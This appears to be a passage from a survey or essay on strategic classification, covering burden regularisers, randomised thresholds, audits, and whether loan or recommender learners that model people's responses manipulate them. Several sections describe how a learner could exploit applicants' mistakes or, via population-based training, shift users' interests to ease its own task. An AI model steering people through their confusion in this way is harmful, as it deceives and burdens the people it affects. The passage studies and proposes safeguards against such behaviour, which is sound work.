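Levanon and Rosenfeld trained classifiers on credit card default data with many values of $\lambda$. A small amount of regularisation greatly improved all three measures and reduced accuracy little or not at all. They conclude that the learner and the people it classifies are not playing a zero-sum game, because several classifiers can be about equally accurate but differ greatly in how well people fare under them.

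This seems to conflict with the trade-off that Milli and colleagues proved, which does hold on the line. There, a bank that minimises the error plus $\lambda$ times the burden keeps $t = 1$ until $\lambda$ exceeds 1/2. It then chooses $t = 1/(2\lambda)$, and every reduction in the burden lowers accuracy.

A second feature can remove the conflict between accuracy and burden. Suppose everyone starts with the same score on two features, and that moving the second costs twice as much as moving the first. A threshold of 1 on the first feature makes no errors and has a burden of 1/4. A threshold of 1/2 on the second also makes no errors, because nobody will move it by more than 1/2, but its burden is only 1/8. Fewer qualified people have to move, which outweighs the higher cost of moving the second feature. The theorem rules this case out by assuming that all ways of reaching the same chance of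 being qualified cost the same. Training only for accuracy does not favour either threshold, but adding a burden regulariser favours the second.

Levanon and Rosenfeld's credit result, like their others, is based on simulated borrower responses. Some of the reduction in burden that came without a loss of accuracy may also be due to imperfect optimisation, since training without a regulariser does not necessarily find the most accurate classifier. How much a real lender could reduce the burden would depend on how hard it actually is for borrowers to change each feature, which the experiment did not measure.

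### Randomising the threshold

Similar people can be treated very differently even when the average burden is low. At $t = 1$, someone who starts at 0 incurs a cost of 1 and passes, while someone who starts at −0.01 gives up, incurs no cost, and fails. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, define individual fairness as a limit on how fast people's expected costs, or their chances of acceptance, may change with their features. They prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed threshold that some people are unable to pass violates every such limit, because both quantities jump at the point where people give up.

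Their remedy is to draw the threshold at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated anywhere. A linear program finds the most accurate such distribution. In the example on the line, if the density may not exceed 1, the threshold is drawn uniformly between 1/2 and 3/2. The chance of passing then rises gradually, from 0 for someone at −1/2 to 1 for someone at 1/2, so neighbours are treated more alike. However, the average error rises from 0 to 6.25%, and the average burden rises slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.27.

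The fairness guarantee also assumes that people respond to the threshold after it is drawn, so the bank would have to announce the threshold and give them time to respond. Zuo and Khalili extend the method to equalize acceptance rates between groups by using a separate distribution for each group. But Hu and colleagues note that a learner can seldom apply different rules to different groups, especially when the groups are defined by a legally protected characteristic.

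### Checking what people claim

Regularisers and random thresholds work only by changing which classifier the learner chooses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give the learner a second tool by adding audits to the model. Without audits, the learner defends against a feature that people can fake by giving it less weight or dropping it, which hurts honest applicants whom the feature would have helped. Audits make faking less attractive, so the learner can keep using the feature.

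Suppose again that every move on the line is a fake and that detection leaves an applicant 2 worse off than acceptance. If the bank detects half of all fakes, the expected penalty is 1, so no move is worth making. The bank can publish $t = 0$, accept exactly the qualified people and impose no burden on them. An expected penalty of 1/2 helps much less. People move up to 1/2, the bank sets the threshold there, and the burden, including the expected penalty, is 3/16 instead of 1/4.

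The full audit doesn't make the bank more accurate, because the bank already makes no errors at $t = 1$. If the bank cares only about accuracy and has to pay for the inspections, it will prefer to leave the burden of moving on qualified applicants. Audits can remove that burden in this example, but someone other than the bank would have to want it removed.

In an example from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, a loan applicant can improve by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or fake a report of her assets, at a cost of 0.2. She loses another 2 if the lender detects the fake. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so she fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so she earns the credential. The two options cost the same when the lender detects 20%.

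Audits sometimes accuse honest people, so more auditing is not always better. In the model, welfare rises with the intensity of auditing until there is just enough to deter gaming, then falls. In the example, detecting more than 20% of fakes would not prevent any more faking, but it could lead to more false accusations.

The learner can also achieve the same deterrence with different combinations of detection probability and loss, since people respond only to the product of the two. A 20% chance of losing 2 deters as much as a 4% chance of losing 10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers rare checks and severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild ones. The firm's policy saves on inspections by relying on harsher penalties, which also fall on honest applicants whom the audit wrongly flags.

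## When is this incentive design, and when is it manipulation?

A rule can burden people heavily without manipulating them. Shops, tax offices and schools influence behaviour by changing incentives, and few people call that manipulation. A learner that trains through a response model does something similar, but it also chooses its rule for the predicted effect on behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Its objective rewards a helpful response equally whether people acted on an accurate understanding of the rule or a mistaken one.

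Here, "manipulation" refers only to what a learner may do to people, though many papers in this field use it for what applicants do to their own features.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three groups, and each has trouble with some familiar example.

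- **Bypassing reason.** Manipulation gets people to act without engaging their reasoning, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Read literally, this leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which people do think about. Read loosely, as any non-rational influence, it takes in graphic warnings about smoking. Some newer versions therefore require only that the influence makes people reason worse.
- **Trickery.** Manipulation leads people into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear. Iago does this to Othello. But peer pressure can work without any trick.
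- **Pressure.** Manipulation makes refusal costly without going as far as coercion. A doctor might let a patient see that refusing a drug will upset him. Most defenders of this view claim only that some manipulation works this way.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend an influential version of the first idea. In *Online Manipulation* (2018) they define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. Their later article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because the person being nagged notices it. AI researchers still use the idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see.

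Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe possible definitions of manipulation using four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so improves its performance in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of it, and may or may not be harmful. They also suggest a rough boundary under which someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't, while manipulation is limited to people who don't know about the influence.

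They apply this to strategic classification only briefly, warning that learners that account for people's responses "may end up manipulating the population". The side effect they mention, greater inequality, is a real harm, but by the boundary they draw, a harm that people can foresee is not manipulation.

### Is a published threshold benign?

Suppose the bank on the line publishes $t = 1$, with acceptance worth 1 and a cost equal to the distance moved. A defender of the bank could call this benign on four grounds, each open to challenge: the rule is public, applicants act on their own reasons, the bank has a legitimate aim, and anyone can refuse.

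The rule is public, but the bank's reasoning may not be. Applicants see that the threshold is 1, but they may not know that the bank would have used 0 if nobody could move, and that it raised the threshold because it expected them to make the effort. Carroll and colleagues find it unclear whether a system's influence is covert when people don't know how someone trained it. One way to decide is to ask whether the influence depends on that ignorance. Here it doesn't, because an applicant's best response depends only on the threshold and the cost of moving. If the bank published its whole calculation, no applicant on the line would have a reason to respond differently to the rule. People might complain or look for another lender, which is a good argument for disclosure.

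Acting on one's own reasons may not rule out manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia article discusses a man who pretends to be suicidal to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who requests his admission. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him. She has no false beliefs and reasons well, yet it seems right to say that he manipulated her by arranging her situation. The bank also arranges its applicants' situation. Its defender can reply that the man lies and misuses a rule written for other people, while the bank sets terms for its own loan and keeps them. The defender can add that acceptance is a real benefit, and that applicants who reach the threshold get it. This reply is less convincing when the terms have little to do with lending. If all movement is gaming, applicants at $t = 1$ spend their effort on something the bank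 considers worthless.

The bank's aim of lending to people who will repay is legitimate, but its objective only counts errors. In the earlier example with two features, two rules made no errors, but one imposed twice the social burden (the cost to qualified people of passing) of the other. A bank that picked the more burdensome rule could not use its aim to justify the extra burden. The defender can accept this and add a term for people's costs. Even so, a good aim would not settle the matter, because manipulation can be wrong to some extent even when it benefits the person manipulated. The encyclopedia's example is a friend who uses manipulative tactics to keep a woman from returning to an abusive partner. Most people would excuse him but would still prefer that he find another way.

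The premise that people can refuse depends most on circumstances. The best-response model predicts that everyone who would gain on balance from changing their features will change them, so the freedom to refuse may mean little in practice. Some philosophers call an incentive coercive when it is so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist it. One reply is that a strong reason to do something is not compulsion, and a loan applicant who declines to change is no worse off than if the bank didn't exist. This reply works well for one lender among many, but poorly for the only provider of housing or welfare payments. Performative power, which measures how much a firm can cause people to change, gives some evidence about which situation applies.

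Open incentives can be objectionable even if all four premises hold. The political theorist Ruth Grant argues in *Strings Attached* (2012) that incentives are a form of power, so a voluntary exchange does not automatically justify them. She asks whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the response is voluntary, and how the incentive affects the character of the people involved. The argument for the bank leaves out character. A teacher who openly announced grade weights that made cheating the best use of an hour would deceive nobody, but would teach students that cheating is rewarded.

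### Five rules without errors

The accounts are easier to compare using specific cases. The five rules below all have zero error on the line, so a learner that only counts errors would score them equally. The last column gives the error each rule would have if everybody understood it perfectly.

| Rule | Who moves | What they get | Error | Error if everyone understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, $t = 1$ | A quarter, all qualified | Acceptance | 0 | 0 |
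| Secret, $t = 0$, and nobody tries to guess it | Nobody | Nothing changes | 0 | 1/4 |
| Published, $t = 0$, and reaching 0 makes people qualified | A quarter, unqualified at first | Acceptance and better qualifications | 0 | 0 |
| Published, $t = 1/2$, and the learner has doubled the cost of moving | An eighth, all qualified | Acceptance | 0 | 0 |
| Published, $t = 0$, and everyone slightly underestimates it | A quarter, all unqualified | Rejection | 0 | 1/4 |

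The published threshold at 1 involves no trickery and conceals nothing that matters. It is open to objection only on the view that manipulation is a form of pressure, and the strength of that objection depends on how badly people need the loan.

The secret threshold would stop working if people discovered it, but it isn't manipulation, because it doesn't get anyone to do anything. People may object to it for other reasons, such as being unable to check or contest a decision made under a secret rule. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes backfires, and it would backfire here. The threshold would become manipulation if applicants started guessing it and the bank counted on them to guess wrong.

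A rule is easiest to defend as benign when it rewards useful effort. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without that incentive. But people can also be manipulated into useful effort. A school that lied about its graduates' job prospects would be tricking people into studying, even if they were later glad they had studied.

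Raising the cost of moving can do good or harm. If all movement is gaming, doubling the cost lets the bank lower its threshold from 1 to 1/2, and the social burden falls from 1/4 to 1/8. A bank could do something like this by making records harder to fake. If reaching 0 makes people qualified, the same change is harmful. At $t = 0$, it lowers the share of people who end up qualified from 3/4 to 5/8, because for some people improving is no longer worth the cost. An error count does not distinguish between these effects, which matters when a learner chooses the cost along with the classifier, as in one of the experiments with the response layer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word "sludge" for deliberate efforts to make an action harder than necessary so that people won't take it. Open sludge is closer to pressure than to trickery, but a form that a lender secretly designed to exhaust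 people would also count as hidden influence.

In the last row, people stop just short of the threshold because they misunderstand the rule. If they understood it, the same people would still move, but they would reach the threshold and pass, so the rule is accurate only because of their mistake. Alan Strudler, a philosopher cited in the encyclopedia, similarly describes a manipulator as changing what someone does by a process that would fail if that person knew about it. None of the other four rules fits that description. Whether the bank has manipulated anyone still depends on how the mistake arose and whether the bank relied on it. A response model can make that reliance explicit.

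### A response model that includes people's mistakes

The generalised model of Levanon and Rosenfeld allows for people who act on mistaken beliefs. It replaces the value of acceptance with a perceived utility $\tilde u$:

$$\Delta(x, z;\theta) = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\tilde u_\theta(x', z) - c(x, x')\big].$$

Here $z$ is private information that affects how a person sees the rule, such as a misreading of the threshold or a rough idea of the classifier formed from other people's results. Levanon and Rosenfeld point out that perceived utility may differ from true utility, which someone has to define separately. Their training objective needs only perceived utility, because that determines how people move. True utility does not appear in it, so training does not penalize outcomes where people act against their own interests.

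They also assume that the learner knows $z$ for the people in its training data, for example from asking them. They intend this as a fuller account of what users know and want, and they don't propose exploiting anyone. But a learner that used their method in the loan case could end up with a data set of applicants' mistakes and a differentiable model of what those mistakes lead to.

To see how a gradient could profit from this, suppose a share $s$ of applicants slightly underestimate the threshold and the rest read it correctly. An applicant who underestimates it and moves will stop just short and fail, so in this group only people who started at $t$ or above pass. For $t$ between 0 and 1, the error is therefore $t/4$ among those who misread the rule and $(1 - t)/4$ among those who read it correctly. The overall error is

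$$\tfrac14\big[(1 - s)(1 - t) + s\,t\big].$$

Suppose the learner can also train something that affects $s$, such as the wording of the notice or the number of conditions in the rule. The slope of the error with respect to $s$ is $(2t - 1)/4$. At $t = 1$ the slope is +1/4, so confusion raises the error and the bank gains by explaining the rule. At $t = 0$ it is −1/4, so each additional percentage point of applicants who misread the rule lowers the error by a quarter of a percentage point.

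If the learner adjusts $t$ and $s$ together in small steps of the same scale, the outcome depends on their starting values. From $t = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, gradient descent ends at $t = 1$ with everyone reading the rule correctly. From $t = 0$ and $s = 0.1$, the threshold rises to about 0.2 and then falls back to 0, while the share of people who misread the rule rises to 100%. The learner can end up confusing people without being programmed to, as long as its response model includes their confusion and it can adjust a parameter that affects it.

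The usual measures would not reveal the difference.

| | Clear rule, $t = 1$ | Misread rule, $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 0 |
| Average utility, everyone | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Average utility, qualified | 3/4 | 1 |
| Average utility, unqualified | 0 | −1/4 |
| Social burden | 1/4 | 0 |

Adding average utility to the training objective would leave the two rules tied, and adding social burden would favour the misread one, because all the wasted effort falls on unqualified people. To avoid this, a learner could compute each rule's error a second time, for people who understand it fully, and reject rules whose error is much higher. This would rule out the misread rule, whose error would be 1/4 if people understood it fully.

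A learner can also use a model of people's mistakes to help them, for example by predicting which explanations they would misread and choosing clearer ones. The test is whether the learner uses the model to correct the mistakes or to rely on them.

### When people want accurate predictions

Levanon and Rosenfeld focus mainly on cases where people's efforts can help the system. For example, people who use a recommendation system usually want its predictions about them to be right. In their terms, a learning problem is incentive-aligned if some classifier makes no more errors after people respond than the best classifier makes when nobody responds.

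This formal condition is weaker than its name suggests, because it concerns only errors. The bank on the line satisfies it because $t = 1$ makes no errors after people respond, and no classifier can do better when they don't respond. But applicants want loans, not accuracy, and both groups are worse off at $t = 1$ than at $t = 0$. The misread rule also satisfies the condition.

A simple model in the same paper shows how the interests of the two sides can come apart even when users do want accuracy. Each user has a private guess about the correct prediction, which is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, and pays to change their features if the system disagrees with it and the change is cheap enough. Users who can afford to change thus always end up with their own guess. Levanon and Rosenfeld prove that responses help the system when

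$$P(\text{cannot change and misclassified}) + \epsilon\, P(\text{can change}) \;\le\; \text{best error if nobody responds}.$$

Suppose 60% of users can change their result, and their guesses are wrong 10% of the time. Suppose also that the classifier is wrong about another 5% of users, who can't change their result. The total error is 5% + (60% × 10%) = 11%. If the best ordinary classifier has an error of 15%, people's responses lower the system's error. But users who trusted their own guesses would be wrong only 10% of the time, so they would do better without the system.

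The paper's main test uses a data set in which 290 people each rated 40 of 300 coats. The system predicts whether a person will like a coat. Simulated users adjust the features they present so that the system's predictions fit a few coats they already know. Levanon and Rosenfeld trained one classifier with the strategic hinge and another with the ordinary hinge. They tried three kinds of user, who judged the fit by squared, hinge or logistic loss.

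Training the classifier to account for people's responses clearly improved accuracy once users had experience with four coats. For users with the squared loss, accuracy was 5.7% higher when they knew 12 coats and 6.4% higher when they knew 24. For the other two kinds of users, it was 3.8% higher with 12 coats, and knowing more coats didn't increase the gain. Users' responses also helped the classifier that ignored them during training.

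The system did best with users who had the squared loss because its model of users assumed that loss. Levanon and Rosenfeld conclude that the system should tell users which loss it assumes, and that users should adopt that loss. Here, predictions improve when users understand the system, but if users understood the misread loan rule, its error would rise from zero to 25%.

The researchers simulated the responses and gave the learner access to users' past experiences in training, so the result shows what cooperation could achieve but isn't evidence that coat shoppers behave this way. A shop also wants more than accuracy. If it earns more on expensive coats, it has an interest in selling them that this objective leaves out and that its customers may not share.

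### Does a gradient through the response amount to intent?

A learner that differentiates through the response is, in some sense, trying to change what people do. Whether this counts as intent depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues report one by Hal Ashton, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

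The bank's training procedure meets all four conditions when it picks $t = 1$. It could have picked other thresholds, it can observe the features people submit, its response model predicts that the qualified quarter will move and the unqualified will give up, and both effects lower its loss. By this definition, it intends both effects. It doesn't intend the cost to applicants, because imposing that cost doesn't itself lower a loss that counts only errors. The cost is a side effect, though a response model with the right costs would predict its size.

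Definitions like this are hard to apply to most AI systems, because their model of the world is implicit. In strategic classification, the response model and the objective are explicit code, so anyone with access can check which responses the learner predicts and how they affect its objective. The intent belongs to the training procedure and the people who set it up, not to the published classifier, which is a fixed formula and does no planning.

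A designer can intend a response without intending to manipulate, as every employer who offers a bonus does. Some philosophers also think that people can manipulate without intending to mislead. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want a certain reaction and be reckless about how one gets it. Michael Klenk describes manipulators as negligent, because they don't care whether their method shows people a reason to do what the manipulator wants. A learner trained only to reduce errors comes close to this description, because it selects for the response regardless of how the response comes about. This does little damage when the rule is clear and the reward is real, but it could do a lot when the learner uses a model of people's mistakes. The designers would be responsible for that damage because they hadn't ruled it out.

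The absence of such a gradient does not settle the question of intent either. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes the presence of an incentive from whether a learner acts on it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and experience. Frozen-response training hides the incentive to change people because it ignores how the classifier affects the loss through people's behaviour.

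Krueger and colleagues tested how easily a change in training can reveal such an incentive. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation in the other at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but makes the next prediction easier. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting zero.

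The next experiment added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning rates. It trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes their settings. The loss function stayed the same, but large populations often learned to make wrong predictions that made their later task easier. Learners that did this by chance scored better, so the procedure copied them.

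In a second test, an agent chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by 1/2 and raised its next reward by 1, and the training was supposed to optimise only the immediate reward. Population-based training again produced agents that gave up reward now for reward later. Even without it, agents trained with a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because the agent rarely changed its behaviour, cooperation usually followed cooperation, so the estimated value of cooperating now wrongly included the benefit of having cooperated before.

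They also simulated a news recommender whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them and leave if they dislike it. Population-based training improved accuracy faster and also changed users' interests more. At the same accuracy, it caused a larger shift in interests among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and a smaller shift among weaker ones. The researchers built the shift into this small simulation, so the results don't measure how much real news feeds change people, but they do show that the choice of training procedure can matter as much as the choice of loss.

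A bank that picks whichever of its frozen-response classifiers does best after people respond could reveal the incentive in the same way.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that no learner benefits from changes it caused. In most versions of the two tests, this reduced failures to close to the level of ordinary training, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

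### Removing the incentive

Designers can also exclude part of people's behaviour from a learner's objective. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) does this for the "delicate state", meaning whatever the designers don't want the system to use as a means to its ends. In its simplest example, a person is standing on a short path. The agent can take a long path for a small reward, or push the person into a river and then take the short path. The method evaluates each plan as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. It can still use the short path when nobody is on it, so it does better than an agent that never does.

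The agent gives up the larger reward it could have had by pushing. How much accuracy a classifier would lose depends on the problem, but we can work it out for the line. If people's behaviour is the delicate state, the designers must decide which behaviour to hold fixed. The bank, for example, could use the features people had before there was any rule, or the features they have now. Carroll and colleagues warn that choices of this kind hide value judgements.

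| What the objective holds fixed | Threshold | Error | Who moves | Average cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | A quarter, all qualified | 1/8 |
| People's current features, with retraining from $t = 0$ | about 1/2 | 1/8 | A quarter, half of them qualified | 1/8 |
| People's features before any rule | 0 | 1/4 | A quarter, all unqualified | 1/8 |

Removing the incentive lowers the bank's accuracy by up to 25 percentage points, but it does not reduce the effect on applicants, measured by how many change their features and how much they spend doing so. Applicants respond to the threshold they see, however the bank arrived at it. Krueger and colleagues make the more general point that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prevent the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally. They often prefer only to remove the incentive, because they don't want a system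 that works to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons.

Removing the incentive has a mixed effect on manipulation. Suppose again that everybody slightly underestimates the threshold. A bank that ignores movement publishes $t = 0$, and a quarter of the population wastes its effort, just as it does when the bank models the mistake and exploits it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent would judge the two banks differently, although their applicants could not tell them apart. But the bank that ignores movement gains nothing from a confusing notice, because its objective leaves out any reaction to the notice. It therefore has no reason to make the confusion worse, and no reason to find out that its applicants are confused.
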